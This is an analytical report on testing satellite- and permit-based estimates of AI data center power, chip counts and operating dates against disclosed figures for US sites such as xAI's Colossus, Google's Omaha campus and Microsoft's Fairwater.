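# Testing Remote Estimates of AI Cluster Size Against Disclosed US Data Centers

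## What an outside observer is trying to measure

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Most of the computation happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends. The accelerators at one site make up a cluster, whether or not they run as a single system. Companies often don't disclose the size of their clusters, so outside observers estimate it from satellite images, permits, power filings and executives' online posts.

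Governments have reason to care about cluster size because a bigger cluster allows a bigger training run. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Campos and Cottier, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its annual threat assessment, expects AI to have a significant impact on national security and wants early warning of changes in what adversaries can do. It also calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A bill described in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal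 Year 2027* (2026) would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a license to export AI technology. That analysis would presumably start from an estimate of how much computing capacity the buyer already has.

Outside estimates of data center capacity can be very rough. Published estimates of China's total capacity vary by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

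### Megawatts, chips and H100-equivalents

Analysts describe a cluster in three units, and mixing them up causes much confusion. An imaginary site with 1,000 server racks shows how they relate. Nvidia's standard rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs, and draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. This example rounds the draw to 100 kilowatts per rack.

IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and networking, excluding cooling and other building loads. The racks at the imaginary site need 100 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that switches and management computers outside the servers add about 14%, which brings IT power to 114 MW.

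Facility power is IT power plus cooling, power conversion losses and other building loads. If a site has 114 MW of IT power and those loads take another 46 MW, its facility power is 160 MW. An analyst who correctly estimates IT power at 114 MW will seem far off if the estimate is compared with a utility's figure of 160 MW for the whole facility. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covered by mid-2026, IT power totaled 15.7 GW and facility power 20.4 GW. Both totals are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

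Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity, which here is 160/114, or 1.4. The industry normally quotes PUE as an average over a year or so, which tends to be a little lower because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites of very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has evidence for a different value.

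The last unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), exists because chips differ so much. It expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. Most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI knows. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) rate Nvidia's B200, the chip in the rack above, at about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76. The imaginary site's 72,000 chips would equal about 180,000 H100e if they are B200s and about 55,000 if they are Ascend 910Cs, so an observer needs to know which chip a rival uses to estimate its capacity from a chip count.

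### From a building to a chip count

Outside observers estimate the number of chips in a cluster rather than counting them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* documents the usual method, a series of inferences in which each step uses the result of the previous one.

1. Find the site. Analysts start from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media, then search satellite pictures for matching buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked there for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. An analyst can miss a site entirely, or mistake some other heavy user of electricity for one: *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, which power draw alone would not distinguish from AI sites.

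2. Identify the cooling and power equipment. The analyst marks each cooling unit, backup generator and substation in a high-resolution picture and decides what type it is. A wrong label can ruin everything downstream, as when Epoch AI took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

3. Estimate megawatts. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to carry it away, so the type, number and size of the cooling units give an estimate of IT power. Generators, substations and permits provide cross-checks. Two cooling units that look the same from above can differ in capacity, depending on the operating conditions their owner has chosen.

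4. Infer the chip type. Unless somebody has disclosed it, analysts guess from who owns the chips and what that company was buying about a quarter before the building opened. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes Nvidia B200s. The company may have put in older chips, or a mixture.

5. Compute the chip count. The analyst divides IT power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server and the network. This assumes a full building, and the operator may have filled only part of it.

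6. Convert to H100e. This is a multiplication by the chip's rated performance, and any mistake about the chip type carries straight into it.

7. Date the start of operation. Capacity passes through three states: installed, when the equipment is in place; energized, when power is connected; and in use, when the chips are running. Satellite pictures show the first fairly well. For the last, analysts look for traces such as water vapor over a cooling tower or the blur of a turning fan, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images. A building that looks finished may still be months away from running its first job.

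Errors multiply along this chain. If an analyst overestimates IT power by a factor of 1.3 and underestimates the power needed per chip by the same factor, the chip count comes out about 1.7 times too high. Errors can also cancel, so a correct chip count may rest on two bad guesses. An accurate estimate of power, chip count or the date capacity comes into use is therefore weak evidence that the other two estimates are accurate.

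### What the satellite sees

The pictures come mostly from electro-optical satellites, whose sensors record sunlight reflected from the ground at visible and near-infrared wavelengths. The images look like photographs taken from above, and their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers.

The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels 10 m wide. They show land being cleared, buildings going up and roofs being added, and new images arrive often enough for an analyst to put approximate dates on those steps. But they are too coarse to count cooling equipment. The cooling towers at Google's data center in Omaha, for example, have fans 5.5 m across, about half the width of a pixel.

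At 50 cm the same fan spans 11 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats 50 cm as the minimum resolution for picking out the parts of a site: data halls, substations, rows of generators, and cooling towers. Air-cooled chillers have much smaller fans, so analysts want 30 cm or finer to count them. In images that sharp, Epoch AI's researchers saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and concluded that they were chillers. The distinction matters because chillers and cooling towers need different formulas.

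Cooling units are the most informative visible feature because AI racks produce so much heat. Other data centers commonly draw around 10 kilowatts per rack, a tenth of what the Nvidia rack draws, and can get by with large fans and air conditioners. At AI densities, liquid has to move heat from the chips to water, which carries it out of the building. The heat then escapes through either a cooling tower, which evaporates water, or an air-cooled chiller, which blows air over refrigerator coils. Both are bulky and normally stand outdoors or on the roof. Some sites do without them, however. Standard Amazon buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips and have no obvious cooling fans outside.

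Backup generators, usually diesel, look like plain rectangular boxes in a row along the building, without fans on top. A substation in the United States looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside its own building, so an observer can identify it only by the cables. A large hall with all three features nearby is very likely a data center, while one with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

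Electro-optical images cannot show the chips at any resolution, because the sensor records only the light that comes off the roof. Even without a roof, a server rack takes up about half a square meter of floor and would cover only five or six pixels at 30 cm resolution. Images come closest to showing the interior during construction. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests that an open foundation may reveal how many rows of racks the builders have planned.

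Researchers disagree about how much it matters that satellite pictures don't show the chips. The same study describes the doubts of Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who argued in late 2024 that chip quantity, chip type and power consumption are difficult to determine from such pictures. According to the study, the chips can't be seen, but the pictures still support broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz are right about the limits of direct observation, so the remaining question is how precise estimates based on inference can be.

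### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI runs the main open database. It began with 13 US sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) and has since expanded abroad. As of December 3, 2026, its researchers estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The data is free to download under a Creative Commons license, according to the documentation in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025). The formulas and many of the assumptions behind them are also public. The entry for Google's Omaha site gives IT power, H100e, likely chip types and cost, and Epoch AI marks its guess about who uses the site as speculative. But the Federation of American Scientists study notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the imagery, so an outsider can more easily redo the arithmetic than identify the equipment.

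SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, has much broader coverage. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 6,000 facilities from undeveloped land to operation, using property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images, with computer vision to speed up the analysis. In September 2026 the firm announced a separate model for China with over 1,000 facilities. Customers, mainly cloud companies, chip and equipment vendors and investors, receive the main model as an Excel workbook. The firm publicly lists the kinds of evidence it uses but sells the site-level figures, so an outsider would have to buy most of them to check their accuracy.

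The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, has published a study of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The study explains how a trained imagery analyst recognizes each feature. It is the most open of the three about this step, which Epoch AI describes in little detail. It is not an independent check on Epoch AI's numbers, because its author worked on the Epoch AI database and the study relies on Epoch AI's calculations for power estimates.

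Where a site's power capacity was unknown, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) predicted it without looking at cooling equipment, using a machine-learning model whose inputs included floor area and climate. This may work well enough for ordinary data centers, but it looks risky for AI sites because Cottier and Bye found nearly identical three-story buildings on one Huawei campus, some with dense cooling on the roof and others with hardly any.

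At a few US sites, the operator, the utility or a customer has published figures based on direct knowledge of the site. These figures can serve as ground truth for checking how accurate remote estimates are. The harder question is how much accuracy at sites in Tennessee or Texas tells us about estimates for places where nobody publishes such figures. In China, as Everlyn and colleagues point out, the biggest tenant of data centers files no annual report with US regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

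## Which disclosures can serve as ground truth

People with direct knowledge of a site can still make mistakes or pick a flattering number, so not every figure they publish is reliable enough to serve as ground truth. The list below ranks their disclosures by how serious the consequences of an error would be for them, from most to least serious. Most of the examples concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because its two Memphis sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, are unusually well documented.

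1. Securities filing. Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the document it files to sell shares to the public. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so chip counts and megawatts for both Colossus sites appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Plans deserve less trust than the rest of such a filing. SpaceX labels its expectations as forward-looking and warns that results may differ materially.

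2. Utility statement. A utility meters the power it delivers, and it has to keep the lights on for everyone else. In an update of May 5, MLGW (2025), the Memphis utility, reported that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW and that xAI had asked for another 150 MW. But a utility can only vouch for its own supply, and MLGW said it had no role in the gas turbines on xAI's property.

3. Permit. An applicant who gives a regulator false figures risks a fine or a refusal. A permit document for Google's Omaha data center states a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 210 MW of cooling. A permit shows what the owner may build, though, and the owner may build less or ignore the limit. The Federation of American Scientists study reports that xAI's permits in Memphis covered 15 temporary gas turbines, while aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025.

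4. Customer announcement. A customer pays for the capacity and will notice if it's missing, but also wants to impress its own customers. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would get more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*.

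5. Press release. Usually only the issuer's reputation is at stake. An example is the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), which announced that the first phase of Colossus 1 had reached "full operational capability" on May 1.

6. Executive's post. On July 22, 2025, Musk posted that 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s, were operational at Colossus 1, according to LatestLY. xAI was a private company at the time, and a rounded or premature number would probably have cost him very little.

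This ranking considers only incentives, and a post can still be accurate. In September 2024 Musk wrote that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). SpaceX gave the same two figures in its filing almost two years later, when an error would have had much more serious consequences.

A high-ranking source can also be useless for a particular test. MLGW (2025) stated on July 22 that it supplied about 0.5 MW to xAI's address on Tulane Road and no power to Colossus 2. There is no reason to doubt this. But xAI was setting up gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi to power the site, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 239 MW by October. A tester who relied on the utility's figure would conclude that Epoch AI's estimate was almost 500 times too high.

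### True statements that can mislead a test

A disclosed figure can describe capacity that is planned, installed, energized or in use, and companies often don't specify which. MLGW did in its May 2025 update. The first 150 MW was energized, and the other 150 MW was planned and still needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies Memphis. Counting the full 300 MW as current would have doubled the estimate of the site's grid power.

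Grid power doesn't show when the chips started running, either. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber, temporary turbines powered the first-phase GPUs before the new substation was connected. A site like this could connect to the grid months after its chips were first used.

"Online" is even vaguer. Four months after Musk's post about the 100,000 H100s, Fortune (2025) reported that the facility wasn't fully online yet and that xAI was running temporary generators while it waited for its first 150 MW from the grid. The two statements could both be true if Musk meant that the chips were installed and some were running, and Fortune meant the whole planned facility. Neither gives the date on which 100,000 chips first worked on the same job.

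SpaceX does properly define one of its measures, "Nameplate Compute Draw", as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their "all-in power draw". SpaceX says this is installed capacity rather than actual consumption, and that it leaves out cooling and power distribution losses. So the measure is useful for testing an estimate of installed capacity, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity is in use.

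Elsewhere in the filing SpaceX uses the phrase "compute power", which is missing from its glossary. This could mean the power drawn by the servers, IT power or facility power. Suppose a company discloses 100 MW of compute power at a site where an analyst had estimated 100 MW of IT power:

- If the company meant IT power, the estimate is exactly right.
- If it meant server power, the true IT power is about 114 MW, with Epoch AI's 14% allowance. The estimate is 12% too low.
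- If it meant facility power, the true IT power is about 71 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. The estimate is 40% too high.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and misreading a single ambiguous phrase in a disclosure can cause an error as large as that margin. Epoch AI infers from the numbers that "compute power" in SpaceX's filing means server power. Anthropic's 300 MW figure is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* treats it as "presumably IT power", but xAI had requested a total grid supply of 300 MW for the entire facility.

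Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, so the company's 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 36 superchips. Musk's 30,000 GB200s could therefore be 30,000 GPUs or 60,000. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who give such numbers usually mean single GPUs, and it counts Musk's figure that way. Counting 60,000 GPUs instead, at about 2.5 H100e each, would raise Colossus 1 from roughly 275,000 H100e to 350,000.

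A power estimate would not easily settle the matter, because the extra 30,000 GPUs would need about 42 MW at 100 kilowatts per rack, only an eighth of the 340 MW of IT power that Epoch AI estimates for the site. But some readings are easy to rule out. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) lists "~30,000 GB200 NVL72" at Colossus 1. Taken literally, that is 30,000 racks with over two million GPUs, which would need about 3 GW, but the same article gives the site's power as about 300 MW.

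### A premature milestone in Ajman

Press releases can be unreliable ground truth. For example, in October 2024 Khazna, an Abu Dhabi data center company, announced a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, another emirate of the United Arab Emirates. Khazna expected it to be operational by the third quarter of 2025 (Cabral 2024). The Federation of American Scientists study compares the company's statements with satellite images of the site.

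Early satellite images are consistent with Khazna's statement in mid-October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the strip was the beginning of a paved road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But in an image from April 3, the foundations were unfinished and the eastern part of the site was still bare ground. Images from May 28 and June 10 show pale material, probably concrete slabs, on top of a dark base layer. An image from August 22 shows thin metal framing, but the eastern end of the main building was still exposed foundation. If Khazna meant this framing, the announcement was at least four months early.

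The Federation of American Scientists study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something other than the framing in the images. The phrase "steel structures" has no fixed meaning, and TradeArabia reported that Khazna was using a modular design to speed up construction, so it's conceivable that the company was counting steel parts finished elsewhere. The statement would then be true, but a tester who took it as the date the frame stood on the site would have marked a correct reading of the images as wrong.

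In the same April announcement, Khazna said it now expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026, about 15 months after the end of the quarter it had first promised. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, the new date is much more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning and Khazna had originally allowed 15. It isn't clear how much of the building the initial phase includes. In December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) still described Khazna as "set to deliver" the Ajman center.

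The problem was the date, which does not cast doubt on the 100 MW figure. A company that reports its building's size accurately may still misreport its progress. Press coverage did not provide an independent check. Data Center Dynamics also reported that the steel structures were complete, but both it and the other trade publication got the claim from Khazna. Whether companies or governments would stage such discrepancies on purpose is a separate problem.

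### What makes a test fair

Suppose a tester has a reliable disclosure and knows its unit, date and state. The estimate also has to meet three conditions.

A remote estimate must predate the disclosure it is tested against. Even an honest analyst who has seen the published figure can adjust assumptions in ways that move the estimate toward it. Epoch AI last updated its Colossus 2 page in August 2026, ten weeks after SpaceX's filing, so the page's current numbers can't count as predictions of what SpaceX disclosed, but numbers from a version archived before June could.

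A disclosure can test an estimate only if it was not an input to that estimate. Good analysts use every source they can find, so the best-documented sites tend to be the worst places to test their estimates. A useful test at such a site requires an estimate that leaves out some of the evidence, for instance one based on cooling equipment alone.

A remote estimate must come with an error range. Without one, there is no way to judge whether an estimate of 400 MW for a 300 MW site is a success. The range must also be narrow enough that the disclosed capacity could fall outside it. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, in line with an expected capacity of 300 MW. That range would also have fitted a 210 MW or 490 MW site.

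Testers can then score estimates of power and chip counts by factor error, the ratio of the estimate to the true value. A ratio suits these quantities because their errors multiply. For a 100 MW site, an estimate of 125 MW has a factor error of 1.25. An estimate of 80 MW has a factor error of 0.8, which is an equally large miss in the other direction because 0.8 is 1/1.25. For dates, a difference in months makes more sense.

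Bias is the tendency to miss in one direction. A tester measures it by taking the geometric mean of the factor errors across many sites. If half the errors are 1.25 and half are 0.8, the mean is 1 and there is no bias, although every estimate is off. If all are 1.25, the bias is 1.25. Bias matters a lot for national totals because unbiased errors mostly cancel, while a shared bias doesn't shrink as the analyst adds sites.

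Statistical coverage is how often the true value falls inside the stated range. (It is unrelated to a database's coverage, which is the share of the world's computing capacity that the database includes.) An 80% range should contain the true value about 80% of the time, and checking this takes many sites. In three independent tests, correct 80% ranges would contain all three true values only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Overconfident ranges that contain the true value only 50% of the time would still contain all three in one case out of eight. So even a perfect record at three US sites would be modest evidence that the stated ranges are right.

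### Circular evidence

A test is circular when the estimate and the figure used to check it come from the same source. They will then agree even if both are wrong.

Epoch AI describes a possible circularity in its data. To guess which chips are in a building, its researchers consult a separate Epoch AI dataset on which companies own which chips. But that dataset's figures for xAI come from Epoch AI's analyses of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon come partly from analyses of Amazon's sites. If the researchers used those figures to infer the chips at the same sites, the two datasets would agree without any new evidence. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its data center analyses.

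That rule is right, but it causes a problem for xAI. If the ownership figures come from the site analyses, they can't independently identify the chips at Colossus, so the analysts have to rely on what Musk and SpaceX have disclosed, which is also the obvious ground truth. For October 2025, Epoch AI's Colossus 2 page cites the filing's figure of about 210 MW of compute power and lists 239 MW of IT power, which is 210 MW plus the standard 14%, so comparing the 239 MW with the filing would mostly test the multiplication.

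Disclosures may also not be independent of each other. Musk's post and SpaceX's filing both give 122 days, but both come from people who run the same project. Their agreement shows that the company's account is consistent, but a disclosure from an outside party such as MLGW is stronger evidence.

### What each US site can test

| Site | Main disclosures | What they can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
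| Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis | Securities filing, utility statements, customer announcement | Chip count and power | Epoch AI uses several of them as inputs |
| Stargate, Abilene | Power and GPU figures from the developer, Crusoe | Power | Some of the six power figures come from Epoch AI's own models |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta's announcements and project filings | Only plans | The figures describe capacity that Meta intends to build |

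Crusoe's GPU figure for Abilene comes from its impact report for 2024, when the site was still under construction, so it is better evidence of the design than of what Crusoe's customers later installed. That leaves only Colossus, of the three, for testing a chip count, and all its chips come from Nvidia.

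## From cooling equipment to megawatts

A chip uses electricity to switch tiny currents on and off, and the resistance of its circuits turns practically all of that energy into heat. The signals that leave the building through network cables carry away a negligible amount.

This makes cooling a better clue to power than floor area is. Owners can leave a big hall half empty at little cost, but they can't run more chips than they can cool. Cooling capacity only indicates the maximum power, though, since the hall may not be full.

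### Towers, chillers and dry coolers

In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through a stream of air and some of it evaporates. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about as much heat as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10°C, so a tower removes a lot of heat for its size. Seen from above, towers form square or rectangular clusters with large round fan openings, according to the Federation of American Scientists study.

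An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator. It uses a compressor to move heat from the building's water into a refrigerant, which fans then cool. It looks like a shipping container with a grid of small fans on top. Johnson Controls advertises a model with up to 3.5 MW of cooling, and Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* uses 3 MW units. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors and pass their heat to other equipment outside, so satellite pictures show only the outdoor equipment.

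A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow air across finned pipes carrying warm water, without refrigerant or evaporation. Many dry coolers have rows of small fans, but the design in Chart Industries' *KALDRIS™ High-Density Dry Cooling System for Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) replaces up to 15 small fans with one that is 24 to 28 feet (7.3 to 8.5 m) across. From above, such a unit is easy to mistake for a cooling tower, although it removes far less heat per fan.

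### The cooling model

Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity correlates strongly with visible features. Its cooling model uses these correlations to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, given the equipment type, number of fans, fan diameter and floor area. For air-cooled chillers, Epoch AI fitted a regression of capacity on the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula, so estimating the capacity of a site with both types, such as Colossus 1, requires both formulas.

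Two more formulas lead from one unit to the whole site:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the equipment removes from power supplies and lighting, which makes total cooling capacity somewhat larger than IT power. Cooling capacity should still be smaller than facility power, because some of the facility's electricity never becomes heat inside the building. The overhead should therefore lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

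The imaginary site has 114 MW of IT power and 160 MW of facility power. An analyst counts 46 air-cooled chillers and assumes each provides 3 MW of cooling, for a total of 138 MW. Dividing by an overhead of 1.2 gives 115 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 161 MW of facility power. Both estimates are about 1 MW too high. If each chiller provided only 2 MW, the site would look the same in the picture but could support only 77 MW of IT power.

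Epoch AI bases its default peak PUEs, 1.2 for the very large cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, on published averages. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and SemiAnalysis assumes 1.35 for a typical rented facility in one post. Peak PUE should be a little higher than average PUE, so by choosing 1.4, Epoch AI implicitly assumes that new AI sites are more efficient than the average large data center. This assumption seems reasonable. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* criticizes Uptime's industry-wide average, around 1.6, because the survey behind it largely leaves out the biggest cloud companies, which tend to be the most efficient.

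A wrong PUE has a limited effect here. Using 1.2 when the correct value is 1.4 makes the estimate of facility power 14% too low but doesn't change the estimate of IT power, which determines the chip count.

Epoch AI refers its readers to similar academic work that estimates cooling capacity from overhead images of urban locations. The cooling on an ordinary city building mostly serves the people inside, so it can't be used to infer much about computers. An analyst of data centers has to add the second half of the calculation.

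### Seven towers or fourteen in Omaha

Epoch AI's main worked example is Google's Omaha site. In a picture of one building, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each. They report that the model's output was 210.5 MW of cooling, and they compare this with the permit's 144,480 gallons per minute. The conversion from flow to heat uses standard industry figures:

1. One cooling tower ton corresponds to 3 gallons per minute, so the flow equals 48,160 tons.
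2. One cooling tower ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts.
3. 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW.

The two results differ by less than 1%, but they don't seem to describe the same equipment. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), the draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, gives 144,480 gallons per minute as the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, or sections with their own fans, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would account for half of the flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW.

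If the model gave 210.5 MW for seven towers, its estimate was too high by a factor of two, and the near-perfect match came from misreading the permit. If the 210.5 MW covers both buildings, the estimate was very close and only the description of the picture is wrong.

The error is probably in the description. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 79 MW of IT power per building, which is hard to reconcile with 210 MW of cooling per building and much more consistent with 106 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) also lists seven towers and 79 MW per building for a Google site just across the river in Iowa.

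Even 106 MW is higher than the formulas predict. With 79 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2, facility power is 95 MW, and cooling capacity should lie between those two figures. Spare towers might explain the excess. At Council Bluffs, Epoch AI saw water vapor over five of the seven towers at each of two buildings and concluded that the buildings were running close to full capacity. An analyst can therefore get the cooling capacity exactly right and still be wrong about IT power, and can use Omaha's permit to check only the cooling capacity.

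NDEE uses the permit's water flow to calculate particle pollution rather than heat, because droplets that drift out of a tower leave their dissolved salts in the air. Calculating heat from flow also requires knowing how much the water cools in the tower, and the convention of 3 gallons per minute per ton assumes 10°F (5.6°C). If the water cools by 8°F, the 14 towers remove 169 MW, and if it cools by 12°F, they remove 254 MW. Epoch AI fairly calls the permit figure "nominal". The figure is good evidence that the model agrees with the industry's usual rating of such towers, but weaker evidence of how much heat these particular towers remove.

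### How accurate is the model?

Epoch AI has published four error figures, which sound quite different because they rest on different comparisons.

| Published error | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of 2 in either direction | Product specifications | Shows what is possible, not what is typical |
| Close to zero | Two sites where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity | Only two cases, and no check on IT power |
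| 77% to 118% of the reference value | Sites with some other figure to compare with, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips | Some reference values are themselves estimates |
| Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | "Additional analysis" | May include estimates that had more than cooling to go on |

The factor of 2 comes from the owner's choice of operating conditions. A dry cooler, for example, removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the water and the outdoor air. On a 35°C day, a unit with water at 40°C removes about half as much heat as an identical unit with water at 45°C, because the difference is 5 degrees instead of 10. Fan speed matters too, and according to the Federation of American Scientists study, an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast their fans turn. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors as large as a factor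 of 2 in practice, presumably because companies that build similar data centers make similar choices.

Omaha is probably one of the two ground-truth cases. The methodology text doesn't identify them or give the number of other comparisons, and the individual errors are in a linked spreadsheet. A range of 77% to 118% would be much more impressive across 30 sites than across four.

The reference values are also uncertain. Epoch AI considers IT power calculated from a chip count more trustworthy than IT power calculated from cooling, and it probably is, but the chip-based calculation includes an assumed 14% for equipment outside the servers. When the cooling model gives 90% of a chip-based value, part of the gap may be an error in the reference.

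Epoch AI applies the 80% figure to "any given IT power estimate". Many of those estimates draw on permits and company statements as well as cooling, so an estimate based on cooling alone could well be less accurate.

The biggest problem is that Epoch AI had already used the reference data to improve the model. It discloses that the maximum error was higher at first and that it then tuned the model using both the reference data and theoretical considerations. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it means the remaining errors at those sites understate the errors to expect at new ones.

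Suppose every reference site has 30% more cooling than it needs. Tuning would then divide the model's IT power estimates by 1.3, and they would match the reference values. At a new site with no spare cooling, the tuned model's estimate would be 23% too low, and this error could not have been detected from the reference data. The risk is greatest where the new site owner's engineering practices differ from those of the companies in the reference data.

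A better test would use equipment that played no part in the tuning, and Omaha may supply some. In its July 2026 public notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*, named after the site's permit holder, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to allow 24 more cooling towers with two cells each. Researchers could apply the current model, unchanged, to pictures of the new towers before looking up the flow in the permit. This would still test estimates of cooling capacity rather than IT power.

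### The wrong kind of fan at Fairwater

Epoch AI's cooling tower formula produced its unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), hot water there flows through a closed loop to cooling "fins" on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, cool it before it returns. Epoch AI calls these air-cooled condensers, but in this report's terms they are dry coolers because they use air to cool a closed loop of water.

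Simple arithmetic comes close to reproducing Epoch AI's mistaken estimate of 1.5 GW. The Omaha permit implies about 7.6 MW per 5.5 m tower fan. At that rate, Fairwater's 172 fans would remove 1.3 GW of heat, or 1.6 GW after adjusting for their roughly 23% larger area. Epoch AI's estimate falls between these two figures, so the tower formula probably worked as intended but was applied to equipment that wasn't a cooling tower.

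This also helps with the puzzle in Omaha. If the model's estimate of 210.5 MW were for seven towers, it would imply about 15 MW per fan, and the same rate would put Fairwater at 2.6 GW or more. The model may have changed between the two calculations, but the simplest explanation is that the 210.5 MW was for 14 towers.

CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives Fairwater's capacity as 337.6 MW, without specifying whether this is IT or facility power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first building. By either figure, the tower formula overestimated capacity by a factor of about four. The 369 MW estimate works out to about 2 MW for each of the 172 fans, roughly a quarter of what a slightly smaller tower fan handles in Omaha.

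In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), published that November, Epoch AI still estimated that each building at the site would use around a gigawatt, but warned that the Fairwater numbers were more speculative than most. Even if this meant facility power, it was about twice what the current estimate implies. Epoch AI doesn't currently list the cooling model among its methods for the Wisconsin site. For a sister site in Georgia, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* does list it, along with drone imagery, which can show the exact type of cooling equipment.

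An error of this kind is far outside the published range. If 80% of estimates were within a factor of 1.4 and the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fewer than one estimate in a million would be off by a factor of four. Epoch AI encountered such an error at Fairwater, which was in its database when the database covered just 13 sites. The researchers rejected the 1.5 GW figure, so it shouldn't count as a failed final estimate. But it suggests that the range of 1.4 describes ordinary variation among correctly identified equipment, and that misidentification is a separate risk with much larger errors.

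The researchers noticed this mistake because the result was absurd. If they had mislabeled only some of the cooling units and got 550 MW, the number would have looked reasonable for a building this size. They would then have needed a permit, a company statement or a closer look at the equipment to catch the error. A picture taken in cold weather might also help, since a working cooling tower often gives off visible vapor and a dry cooler doesn't.

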